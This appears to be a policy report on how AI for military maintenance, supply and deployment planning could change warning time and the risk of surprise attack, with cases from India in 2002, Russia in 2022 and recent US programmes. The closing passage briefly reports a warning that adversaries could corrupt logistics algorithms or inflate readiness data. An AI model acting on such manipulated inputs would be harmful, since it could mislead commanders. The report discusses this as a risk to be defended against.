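India's main attacking formations, three armoured strike corps, were based far from the border. They took nearly three weeks to arrive, according to the political scientist Walter Ladwig, or nearly a month, according to RUSI's *India and the Four Day War*. Pakistan's bases were much closer. An Indian general who commanded a corps on the border told The Week (2021) that this cancelled out India's early start. By the time the strike corps were ready, the retired brigadier Gurmeet Kanwal recounts, foreign governments had persuaded India to give Pakistan's ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, a chance to act against the militants. On 12 January 2002, four weeks after the mobilization order, Musharraf promised to do so.

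Faster support might therefore have let India attack before diplomacy produced anything. But slow mobilization cannot fully explain the outcome. On 14 May 2002 gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu. By then India's forces had been at the border for months, and the government still did not attack. RUSI lists Pakistan's nuclear weapons and American pressure among the other explanations for India's restraint, and both would have applied in January too.

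India kept its forces in place for ten months, whereas Israel had struggled to do so for three weeks in 1967. The main reason is that India used regular troops. The long deployment gave diplomats more time, but it also meant the two armies were already facing each other when the gunmen struck in May.

Kanwal reports that a minister told parliament the operation cost 80 billion rupees. India's National Security Advisory Board had put the cost of sustaining the deployment at 70 million rupees a day, or about 21 billion over ten months. If both figures are right, most of the money went on other things, presumably including moving troops and equipment to the border and back. Better logistics software could lower those transport costs.

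Kanwal thinks the most important lesson for India was how long its strike corps took to mobilize. According to RUSI, the army announced a doctrine called Cold Start in April 2004. Ladwig's *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?* describes its purpose as mobilizing quickly and carrying out limited attacks without provoking Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. Smaller groups near the border would seize some ground while the rest of the army was still getting ready.

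How far India's doctrine of rapid attack existed outside newspapers and journals is uncertain. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, all the writing about it relies on two sources, one of which is a May 2004 opinion piece that cites no evidence. Pakistan nevertheless developed a short-range nuclear missile to use against advancing Indian troops. *Deterrence Adrift?* (2016) warns that even a limited Indian ground offensive could lead to nuclear war. India's search for speed, real or exaggerated, thus contributed to a more dangerous Pakistani nuclear posture.

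If slow mobilization did help keep the peace in January 2002, that benefit was temporary, because the Indian army treated slowness as a fault to correct. In May 2025, 15 days after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India attacked targets in Pakistan with aircraft and missiles without first sending its strike corps to the border. The fighting lasted four days. In that kind of conflict, AI that helps keep aircraft flyable matters more than AI that helps move tanks across India.

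### Russia before February 2022

Russia visibly massed troops near Ukraine for months before it invaded on 24 February 2022. The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence found President Vladimir Putin's intentions much harder to determine than the build-up. *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* (Isachenkov, 2022) reported on 18 January that Moscow was sending an unspecified number of soldiers from its far east to Belarus for joint exercises. As in 1973, an exercise could explain troop movements that an attack would also require.

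Ten days later, three American officials disclosed that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. Current and former officials considered such concrete signs critical to judging whether Russia was ready to invade, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022). The analyst Michael Kofman, quoted in The Jewish Press (2022), thought that some elements were still missing but that Russia might be able to start a military operation within a few weeks. Russia invaded just under four weeks later.

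An American official told CNN's Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance that the Russian blood supplies at Ukraine's border were not an absolute indicator of an invasion. Ukraine's defence ministry suggested that the reports might be part of Russia's psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*.

The United States and Britain were convinced that Russia would invade Ukraine, but European intelligence services refused to believe them, according to an investigation in the Taipei Times (2026) based on more than 100 interviews. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports a senior Ukrainian official's recollection that the French and Germans told President Volodymyr Zelensky to ignore the warnings as nonsense. German intelligence accepted that Russia might take some military action but rejected the idea of a full-scale invasion. Bruno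 Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and needed Polish help to get out.

These governments disagreed about whether Putin would think an invasion worthwhile, not about where the Russian army was. France's chief of the defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, explained soon after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost, but this led them to conclude wrongly that Russia would not invade. The Americans and British predicted the attack but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly.

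Russia's poor preparation also made the signs harder to interpret. Pottinger and Turpin write that battalions on the border believed they were taking part in an exercise and carried only a few days' rations. An analyst who expected an invading army to look well supplied would have had reason to doubt that an invasion was coming.

Russia's visible build-up before its 2022 invasion gave Ukraine's partners weeks to act, and Britain had begun delivering anti-tank weapons by mid-January. The Intercept explains that Putin's plans could not stay secret for long because each order had to reach more and more officials. If software did more of the planning and supply work, fewer people would need to know, and foreign services would have fewer conversations to intercept. The warning did not prevent the war, so a shorter one would have weakened Ukraine's defence without necessarily making the attack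 more likely.

European governments had tried to make such build-ups less alarming by agreeing to announce their exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 they promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted in 1990 and later revised, requires states to give notice of activities with at least 9,000 troops, normally 42 days ahead, and to allow observers once there are 13,000 (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012).

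The Vienna Document makes an exception for "snap" exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops. A government has to announce such an exercise only when it starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. The exception lets armies test how ready they really are, but it also lets a government bring a large force to a border without notice. By late 2020 both Russian and Western forces were holding snap exercises near borders more often, according to the article on the Vienna Document on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Russia was objecting to an update of the rules.

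The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) suggested that Russia could ease Western concerns by being more open about its unannounced readiness checks, without waiting for a new agreement. Openness would have done Russia little harm if the checks were only tests. A government that wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack would have refused, so a refusal would have been useful evidence of that aim, though not proof, because armies also have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

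Support AI would make the exception for snap exercises more important by shortening preparation. An army that needs 30 days to prepare gains little surprise from a snap exercise, because its neighbours can see the preparations beforehand, but one that needs only a few days could prepare almost entirely under the exception. The notification thresholds also count only troops and heavy weapons, so moving fuel, spare parts or blood does not trigger the duty to give notice. A government could therefore put much of what an attack needs in place before it had to tell anyone, and agreements on military AI that copied these thresholds would have the same limitation.

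## What AI has done for maintenance and readiness

Quick work by ground crews helped Israel's first strike succeed in 1967, and armed forces now hope AI will make their repair crews more productive. The United States has published much about its attempts, including encouraging reports from individual units, but it has made very few comparisons. Its readiness figures have mostly fallen.

### How predictive maintenance works

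Mechanics can replace a part after it breaks, at fixed intervals, or when the evidence suggests that it will soon fail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, illustrates the choice with a tyre in *Military Readiness* (2022). Crews that wait for the tyre to burst may also have to repair the suspension, and crews that change every tyre after 30,000 miles will throw some good ones away. Predictive maintenance aims to replace each one shortly before it fails:

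1. Sensors record how a component is behaving, and repair records show when similar ones failed.
2. A model uses both to estimate how long the component will last. The model may use AI, though simpler statistics sometimes do the job.
3. The unit orders a replacement before it needs one.
4. Mechanics fit the new part at a convenient time, ideally when the aircraft is in the hangar anyway.
5. They record what they found, which helps to correct later estimates.

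The benefit shows up in availability, the share of time in which a machine is fit for use:

availability = time between maintenance ÷ (time between maintenance + downtime)

An aircraft that runs for 100 hours between repairs and then spends 60 hours in the hangar is available 62.5 percent of the time. If crews cut the 60 hours to 40 because the part is already on the shelf when the aircraft comes in, availability rises to 71.4 percent. A fleet of 100 would then have about nine more usable aircraft on an average day.

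Predictive maintenance improves readiness less if crews replace parts too early. It may not improve readiness at all if the new part has not arrived, because an aircraft with a safety warning may then stay on the ground as long as it would have after a breakdown.

| Situation | Hours between maintenance | Hours down | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| Forecast, part on the shelf | 100 | 40 | 71.4% |
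| Same, but crews act 10 hours early | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| Crews act 10 hours early, part out of stock | 90 | 60 | 60.0% |

In the last row, the fleet is slightly worse off than without the software. Shortages may grow at first, because units ask for new parts before they can send in the old ones for overhaul.

### Slow adoption since 2002

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that none of them had fully done so on any of the weapon systems it reviewed. Several offices shared the work in each service, usually without the authority to make others act. The number of uniformed maintainers had fallen by about 29,000 since 2007, and those who remained had little time to service equipment before it broke.

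Some of them also distrusted the predictions, with reason. When the Navy first tried the method on a warship, the destroyer USS Mason, the crew ignored the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the sailors acted on more of the prompts.

Every service has since named one organisation to lead the work. By January 2026 GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented. Six of the seven still open are for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance or to report its results. The Navy has had a dashboard for this since 2025, while the Army expected to develop its measures in 2027.

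Use of the newer tools is still limited. In July 2026 Air Force officials told reporters that most of their AI work on maintenance consisted of experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who manages the bomber programmes, called turning old records into reliable forecasts "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Forecasting software already helps maintain the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130. Engineers are testing tools that identify which parts are most likely to ground an F-16, and they expect to bring AI into B-52 maintenance within a year.

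### Estimates and measurements

The organisations that run the projects report most of the published gains. The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance on its amphibious assault vehicles cut downtime by 32 percent and raised availability by 6 percent. These figures fit the formula if the vehicles were already available about four-fifths of the time. But the Marine Corps told GAO that it was not tracking its measures effectively, and Army officials said they lacked metrics or historical data good enough to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

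Some of the reported savings are also small. The Air Force credited the method with avoiding 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 transport planes in just under two years, or about ten hours per plane.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gives a larger figure. It says the Air Force had 40 percent less unscheduled maintenance on high-priority aircraft subsystems after adopting software from C3.ai, and the Army recorded 24 percent fewer severe malfunctions in flight. These are before-and-after figures from an office that promotes such products, and they cover selected subsystems. If those subsystems account for a quarter of the 60 hours of downtime in the example above, a 40 percent cut would save six hours and raise availability to 64.9 percent, or about two more available aircraft in a fleet of 100.

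None of the services seems to have published a proper trial, which would give the software to some squadrons and not to others, then compare their aircraft. The closest is a test at the research organisation RAND, reported in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024). Air Force squadrons deploy with kits of spare parts that should last 30 days, and planners choose the parts using a model that assumes a fixed probability distribution for failures. The researchers trained several machine-learning models on past records for the A-10C attack aircraft and compared their forecasts with the existing model's.

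The AI forecasts were better and made the kits much more cost-effective. However, the existing model did nearly as well once the researchers updated it with data, so much of the improvement came from using the records at all. Extracting those records was slow manual work. The test measured forecasts rather than flying, so it cannot show how many more missions a squadron would complete with a better kit.

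### Mission-capable rates

If predictive maintenance had a large effect across whole fleets, mission-capable rates should reflect it. The latest public figures for the whole Air Force cover fiscal year 2024. The average across aircraft types was 67.15 percent, down from 71.24 percent two years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. Weighted by fleet size, the average was 62 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025).

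The F-35 fighter has done worse. Its mission-capable rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), and only a quarter of the fleet could perform all its missions. Part of the latest drop came from the programme accepting new jets that could not yet fly missions while their software was late, and had little to do with repairs.

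The Air Force's early trials of predictive maintenance included the C-5 and KC-135 fleets, both of which are in poor shape. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the C-5 had a mission-capable rate of 37 percent, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The KC-135 tanker missed its availability and readiness standards every year from 2019 to 2025, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026).

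These figures do not prove that the software failed, because both aircraft are old, the early projects covered only some components, and the rates might have been lower still without the software. Low rates also predate the tools. Everstine's *U.S. Military Services Confront Worsening Aircraft Readiness Rates* reports that only one American military aircraft type, a Bell helicopter due for retirement, beat its goals in most years from 2015 to 2024. But the rates rule out a large improvement across the Air Force so far. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* forecasts that fighters' average availability will decline between 2026 and 2040, mainly because a growing share of them will be F-35s.

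### Parts and technicians

Better forecasting could fix only some of the F-35's parts shortages. Programme officials told GAO that maintainers used to wait until parts ran out before ordering more, instead of using the available data to predict when to order. Forecasting would help with that, but factories cannot make some parts, including the canopy, fast enough no matter when they are ordered. The programme's plan to reach an 80 percent mission-capable rate by 2030 needs an extra $13.7 billion, more than half of it for spare parts and repair materials.

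Tanker crews described similar limits. Some KC-135s stay on the ground for months because a part is missing. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies parts to all the services and has its own AI agents for supply work, told GAO that back orders were at a record high. One base had filled all its maintenance posts, but about 75 percent of the maintainers lacked the necessary experience.

A change to the maintenance schedule may improve availability as much as the better-known software projects. Air Force officials were discussing sending tankers to the depot every six years instead of every five, which they estimated would make about 6 percent more of them available. The Marine Corps reported the same figure for its vehicles after 18 months of predictive maintenance.

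### The Army's AIAM assistant

Software can also help technicians who lack experience. The Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance tool (AIAM) answers soldiers' questions about repairs. It runs in a web browser on a phone, tablet or laptop and draws on 200 to 250 technical manuals that the Army has digitized, according to *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026). Soldiers can also use it to record a fault for a supervisor to check or to contact a civilian expert by video or chat, and supply clerks can use it to see what parts are in stock.

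The first version of the Army's AI maintenance tool often invented answers. The developers reduced the problem by having the AI find and quote the relevant passage in a manual. The Army opened the tool to the other services in March 2026 (Chmielewski, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26*). The development team then showed it to soldiers preparing their equipment at the National Training Center in California (Chmielewski, 2026, *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*).

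About 4,000 users have given feedback, mostly asking for more equipment or for changes to the repair procedures. This shows that soldiers want the tool, but not how much time it saves. In the U.S. Army's *CECOM Integrated Logistics Support Center transforms to advance its mission in 2025*, the command that developed AIAM credits it with "significantly reducing diagnostic time." If finding the fault took 10 of the 60 hours of downtime in the earlier example and the tool cut those 10 hours to 5, availability would rise from 62.5 to 64.5 percent.

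AIAM does not yet predict failures. Colonel Cory Armstead, one of the officers in charge, told Lawrence that forecasting repairs "is the vision". For now, the tool might be most useful to a unit cut off from its usual experts, because a less experienced mechanic could attempt a repair that would otherwise have to wait.

### A steady gain or a peak on a chosen date

Mission-capable rates are averages over a year, but a government planning an attack cares about one week. Suppose that 62 of 100 aircraft are usable and that 15 of the other 38 are in the hangar for inspections that could safely wait a month. If the commander postpones those inspections, 77 aircraft are ready on the chosen day. That is a gain of 15, compared with the nine that faster repairs added in the first example. The postponed inspections then come due with the next round, and the number of usable aircraft might drop to 47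 for a while.

Air forces have always been able to do this without AI. Units can also borrow aircraft from one another or strip parts from some to keep others flying, as tanker crews already do. This may be one reason low average readiness does not prevent a large campaign. The F-35 fleet was in poor shape on paper in 2026, yet *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (Ceder, 2026) reports that senior officials praised its performance in combat over the Middle East. The officials had an obvious interest in praising it, but American forces did hit thousands of targets in that war.

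A steady improvement in readiness gives a state more usable aircraft whether it attacks or is attacked. Peaking readiness for a particular date mainly helps the side that chooses the date, so it raises the chance of winning by striking first but does little to help a state survive a surprise attack. A government whose aircraft are at their peak also knows that overdue inspections will soon ground some of them, which gives it a reason to act before then.

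AI could make peaking easier by showing which inspections can safely wait and for how long. Better spare-parts kits would help a force sustain its peak, so the RAND test is more relevant to a crisis than most of the other evidence. The kits would also help a squadron operate from a remote airfield after an attack on its main base. But Zhang and colleagues doubt that kits based on peacetime records would be adequate in war, when aircraft fly harder and rare failures may become more common.

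Readiness also depends on pilot training. An expert at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, said fighter pilots were flying about one sortie a month in 2026 and need around nine to count as combat-ready (Stassis 2026, *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum*). More flyable aircraft would let them train more, but a commander has to start the training well before the date the force is needed, and a rival can see the extra flying.

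In September 2026 the Air Force began a campaign to make more B-52s and B-1s mission capable by speeding up parts deliveries and depot work, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*. The B-52 can carry nuclear weapons. If the campaign succeeds, or if AI forecasts add to the gain, Russia and China will face more usable B-52s without knowing which mission the extra ones are for.

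### What a rival can see

Foreign governments can read the F-35's poor readiness rates in a public report, but they cannot see the exact rates for the tankers because the Pentagon made GAO leave them out of the published version. Tankers determine how far other aircraft can fly, so a rival would particularly want to know how many of them work. It might take the secrecy as a sign of hidden strength, although GAO did disclose that the tankers' rates were below standard.

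Even exact rates would not show how much the software contributed. If the Army cannot isolate that effect with full access to its own records, a foreign intelligence service has little chance of doing so. It would have to rely on indirect signs such as sortie counts, or on official claims like the 40 percent cut in unscheduled maintenance. A rival that applied that figure to the whole fleet would greatly overestimate the gain.

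A temporary rise in readiness may leave more visible signs than a steady improvement does. A rival that regularly photographs American depots might notice fewer aircraft than usual arriving for overhaul. But it could not easily tell whether commanders were postponing work before an attack, or whether a maintenance forecast or a change in the overhaul interval from five years to six had made the visits unnecessary.

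## What AI has done for supply and movement

A repaired aircraft still needs fuel, ammunition and spare parts wherever it will fight, and staff have to plan how to get them there. AI has produced clearer savings in this planning than in maintenance, mostly by reducing the hours staff spend gathering information, but it has not made the ships and cargo planes move any faster.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

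US Transportation Command began using the Maven Smart System in 2025, largely because its commander, General Randall Reed, pushed for it, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). Data scientists built its 33 or so applications at the start of the war with Iran. They had previously worked in a separate building, but operators now brought them problems in person, and they had 24 hours to deliver a first working version, Vincent reports. Some of the tools are still in use.

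The commander's 15-second daily summary saves 12 to 15 hours of staff work a day, if each of the four or five people who used to write it needed three hours. Another tool picks out State Department cables that could affect transport, such as those reporting that a country has restricted the use of its bases or airspace. This tool may matter more for movements, since a planner who learns of an airspace closure an hour after the cable arrives can still reroute a flight before it takes off.

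These figures come from the officer responsible for the tools, and they measure office work, not how soon cargo arrived. But the war did test deliveries. Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and struck American bases, and the loss of regional fuel infrastructure forced the US Navy to rethink how it supplies ships at sea (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics*). Transportation Command sent aircraft and other traffic through different ports and airfields and spread its fuel across more sites.

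Reed said in April that information technology and "some 'smart' systems" had helped the commands share the same information and develop options faster. But Reed also pointed to work with no obvious link to AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Transcom had spent a year and a half connecting the regional commands' supply networks, and much of the fuel came from the Pacific command's network. The war therefore shows that American logistics could recover from attacks, but not how much software contributed to the recovery.

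### Faster options for nuclear planners

In June 2026 Reed gave a joint interview with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. Reed said AI let Transportation Command generate options for Correll "faster and sooner", so that Correll could develop a plan of operations faster. AI also helps predict weather and sea states, so planners know where they can speed up traffic and where they must reroute it. Neither commander gave a figure for the time saved.

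Correll promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons. But when asked in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* how the two commands depend on each other, he gave global strike, the ability to hit targets anywhere in the world, as the "obvious" example. A foreign reader would learn from this that cargo-scheduling software also helps prepare long-range strikes, which adds to the entanglement problem.

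### The Defense Logistics Agency's software agents

The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides fuel, food, medical supplies and spare parts, had nearly 200 AI agents running on their own by September 2026, according to *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

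The number may overstate how much has changed, because some of the agents may be older automations under a new name. Ten months earlier, the agency's own article *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025) had already reported nearly 200 automations. It described them as robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules to do repetitive office work.

The agency estimated that the automations saved 300,000 hours of work a year, about the work of 150 full-time employees. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes how staff at one branch who know a routine job well build the bots for it themselves. The agency still has record back orders, so the saved hours have not yet ended the shortage of parts.

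Better forecasting might ease the shortage more than faster paperwork would. Brad Bunn, vice director of the Defense Logistics Agency, said that the better the agency can forecast demand, the better it can signal to industry what to make. In September 2025 the director, Lieutenant General Mark Simerly, counted about 56 AI models in development, testing or use. But in the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), its chief information officer said that analysts still spend much of their time collecting data from separate sources and that some of the data they need is missing.

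### The Marines' trial in the Pacific

To find out whether a deployed unit has everything it needs, a Marine planner searches several databases, compares supply levels with maintenance records and builds a spreadsheet. Collecting the data for a whole theatre can take several days. Hlad reports that Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether a program called Manifest can collect the data in a few hours or almost at once. The program would also compare several possible plans by their effects on readiness, cost and risk.

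Tagup, the company that makes Manifest, says that Marine medical units using it cut their purchasing costs by 25 percent and the amount of material they handled by 30 percent, without any loss of readiness. The company has an interest in these numbers, and it is easier to save on medical supplies than on jet fuel. Still, reducing the amount of material would help more directly in a crisis than speeding up paperwork, because there would be less to ship.

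Other commands are buying similar tools. The Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command uses AI for supply in the Pacific, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools* reports that the Pentagon has also awarded contracts for a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which should help planners anticipate shortages.

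### A proposal for resupplying artillery

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study, gives the most detailed account of how such a tool could work, though the system it describes does not exist. It examines how AI could keep Army artillery supplied with ammunition. Maven already lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If the guns fire faster as a result, they will run out of shells sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

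| Step | What staff do now | What the proposed system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Estimate it from planned targets and the enemy's situation | Take it from the targets already in Maven |
| Count stocks | Collect reports from each unit, which are often incomplete or wrong | Receive digital reports almost in real time |
| Write the order | Check the reports and search for available stock by hand | Keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve |
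| Plan the delivery | Coordinate transport and routes with every unit involved | Suggest routes from a live map, as parcel companies do |

An AI logistics planning system is expected to produce a delivery plan in minutes. When a road is cut or a target changes, it could work out the effects on every other delivery and produce a new plan just as quickly. Officers could use the saved time to respond faster or to review more alternatives. In a crisis, extra review would be more reassuring, but a commander under pressure may not choose it.

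The estimate rests on a comparison with companies such as UPS and Amazon, which solve larger scheduling problems every day. Those companies don't deliver under attack, and the Army is still working on how to plan routes off-road and under attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco nevertheless see scattered data as a bigger obstacle than the software, since Army transport companies and depots keep separate records on their own trucks, drivers and shells.

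The people who hold this data may be reluctant to share it, because others could misread it or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon set out to improve data sharing twenty years ago. Since then the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their own units, but have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks and trucks. In January 2026 the defense secretary again ordered them to open up their data.

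If that order works, American supply planning could improve suddenly, because commercial software already exists and the obstacle is mainly bureaucratic. A rival would see almost none of the change, because it would involve no new trucks or depots.

### How much time faster planning can save

A tool that makes planning ten times faster doesn't make a deployment ten times faster. Suppose that a force takes 30 days to get ready and arrive, and that planning takes 3 of them. A tenfold speed-up cuts the planning to 0.3 days, so the whole deployment takes 27.3 days, a saving of 9 percent. If planning takes 10 of the 30 days, the deployment takes 21 days, a saving of 30 percent. In general, if planning takes P of T days and software makes it s times faster, the new total is

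T − P(1 − 1/s)

Even instant planning would save only P days, so once the software is reasonably fast, its quality matters less than the size of P.

In *The Role of Logistics in Deterrence*, Gillett, a Marine officer, gives real deployment times for comparison. He used a database of international crises since 1945 and found 52 in which the United States openly sent conventional forces. The first forces arrived after 14.9 days on average if the region already had bases, staff and stocks, and after 48.7 days if it did not. The table applies the tenfold speed-up to both averages.

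| Deployment | Days now | If planning takes a tenth of the time | If planning takes a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical case | 30 | 27.3 | 21 |
| Average to a prepared region | 14.9 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Average to an unprepared region | 48.7 | 44.3 | 34.1 |

Even in the best case for software, reaching an unprepared region would take more than twice as long as reaching a prepared one takes today. Stocks and bases may not account for all of that difference, since the United States prepares the regions it cares most about and probably decides to act sooner there. Some of the 48.7 days may therefore be time a president spent deciding, which logistics software will not shorten.

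Most of the remaining time is spent on transport. A cargo ship sailing at 18 knots takes about two weeks to cross 6,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Gillett cites an estimate that sending five divisions and ten air wings from the United States would mean moving about a million tons, which would take a month or more in ideal conditions. Aircraft can't replace the ships, because a C-17 transport plane carries at most about 85 tons, and moving a million tons would take nearly 12,000 full loads.

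Ports also cause delays because, for safety, they may hold only a limited quantity of explosives at a time. CSIS's *Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War* (2025) notes that American munitions for Ukraine had to arrive at a careful pace for this reason. If software brought the ships in sooner, they would have to wait outside the port. Such software cannot shorten production either. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, estimates that replacing some of the munitions most depleted by the Iran war could take up to 64 months.

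Better plans might save more time than faster planning. If movement takes 27 of the 30 days and is proportional to tonnage, sending 10 percent less saves 2.7 days, as much as doing the three days of planning ten times faster. The Marines' medical units claim a much larger cut, but medical supplies are a small part of the load. According to Gillett, American ground forces dispersed across the western Pacific would need 300 to 600 tons of supplies a day and the aircraft another 2,500 to 3,500, mainly fuel and ammunition.

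Faster planning software helps a defender more than an attacker. An attacker can plan months ahead in secret, so the software takes little off the preparation time that a rival can see. A defender has to adapt its plans after it recognizes the threat, and again whenever an enemy closes a port, so planning could easily take 10 of the 30 days in the calculation. In the earlier model of warning, a defender that needed 15 days to respond was ready 5 days early. If planning takes 5 of those 15 days and software makes it ten times faster, the defender is ready 9.5 days early.

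This is the best argument that AI for supply planning is stabilizing, but it is limited because a state that improvises an attack during a crisis also has to plan in a hurry, as the Kaiser wanted his generals to do on 1 August 1914.

### What faster deployment did in past crises

Gillett's data also bear on whether faster deployment calms or escalates a crisis. Of the 52 crises to which the United States sent forces, 73 percent eased or ended, 15 percent escalated, and the rest showed no clear effect. The first forces arrived after an average of 35 days in the crises that eased and 57 days in those that escalated.

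Gillett takes this as strong evidence that speed makes a deterrent credible. But 15 percent of 52 is only eight crises, so one or two very slow deployments could account for much of the gap. Governments may also respond slowly to crises they care less about, and opponents may notice the lack of interest rather than the delay.

Gillett's best example is Kuwait in October 1994. Iraq moved two divisions of its Republican Guard to the Kuwaiti border, and the United States flew in 4,000 combat troops in two days, with 36,000 more on the way within another three. Their equipment was already there, because the United States had spent three years building up stocks and bases in the region. A similar deployment in 1990 had taken 30 days. The speed surprised Saddam Hussein, who withdrew the divisions. In 1950, by contrast, Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South partly because he thought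 the Americans could not arrive in time to stop it.

Iraq had little means of stopping the reinforcements in the Kuwait crisis, but China would have many. Gillett cites a war game in which Chinese weapons soon made it impossible to move supplies around the western Pacific. A state with such weapons might respond to faster American deployments by attacking ports and airfields earlier. The Kuwait crisis therefore suggests that speed can deter a rival that cannot interfere with the deployment, but it is much weaker evidence about a rival that can.

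### Randomizing supply routes

In September 2026 Reed told a conference that American supply lines were too predictable. Military logisticians, like commercial ones, had built systems for peacetime efficiency, with regular routes and just-in-time deliveries, and rivals with AI can now find the patterns and attack them. Reed's goal was to move to "sustainable, randomized push logistics", in which the supplier sends what it expects a unit to need without waiting for a request, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026).

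Choosing routes at random protects convoys by making them harder to predict. Suppose a convoy can take a fast road, where an ambush would destroy it 80 percent of the time, or a slow road, where an ambush would destroy it 40 percent of the time, and the enemy can ambush only one road. If the convoy always takes the same road, the enemy learns this and destroys it 80 percent of the time on the fast road or 40 percent on the slow one. If the convoy chooses at random, taking the fast road one time in three, the enemy destroys it about 27 percent of the time, whichever road the enemy picks.

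Software can choose convoy routes at random and then rearrange everything else to fit. A commander with two roads could choose between them by rolling dice, but when hundreds of convoys share ports, fuel stops and drivers, each change of route disrupts other deliveries.

Under the formal models, this should make a first strike less attractive, because an enemy that doesn't know where the fuel will be next week cannot be sure of destroying it in an opening attack. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing on Transportation Command, a senator said that China and Russia know how much American power depends on this system, so they have reason to consider such an attack.

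The same randomness removes patterns that a rival uses for warning. Suppose a force sends 40 convoys a week to a border region, ten on each of four roads, and its neighbour can watch only one road. Preparing an attack takes 12 extra convoys a week, or three on each road. With a fixed schedule, the neighbour sees 13 convoys instead of the usual ten and knows within a week that something has changed.

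If each convoy takes a random road, the watched road carries 13 or more convoys in about 18 percent of ordinary weeks, so a single week with 13 means very little. The neighbour would have to watch for about four weeks before the surplus was so large that chance would produce it less than one time in forty.

In the warning model, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defender needs 15 days to respond, a defender that recognizes the preparations after one week is ready eight days before the attack can begin, while one that takes four weeks to recognize them is ready 13 days after.

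A neighbour that can watch the depot as well as the road does much better, because randomizing the routes doesn't change the number of trucks that leave, and it can still count 52 instead of 40. CSIS thinks satellite surveillance is making secrecy in logistics increasingly impossible, which suggests that random routes would hide little from the United States, Russia or China. They would hide more from a middle-sized state that depends on a few satellite passes a day. Large ships have fewer routes to choose from, since they have to use a few straits and the ports that can handle them.

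Push deliveries may hide more than random routes do. When a unit has to ask for ammunition, a large delivery suggests that the unit expects to use it. When the supplier routinely sends ammunition ahead of need, an analyst can infer little about the unit's plans from the same delivery.

If a force randomizes its deliveries all year, a rival loses the pattern for good. If it randomizes them only when a crisis begins, the rival keeps its usual warning signs, but the switch becomes a new one. The rival could easily take it for preparation for an attack, even if the force only wanted to protect its convoys. A government worried about this could announce its total deliveries to a region while keeping the routes secret. Its convoys would still be protected, and neighbours who trusted the figures could see whether the total was rising.

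### False data

Reed also warned that adversaries could lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" by manipulating the algorithms they rely on. According to CSIS, an enemy could do this by inflating the readiness figures in a database or by misdirecting supplies.

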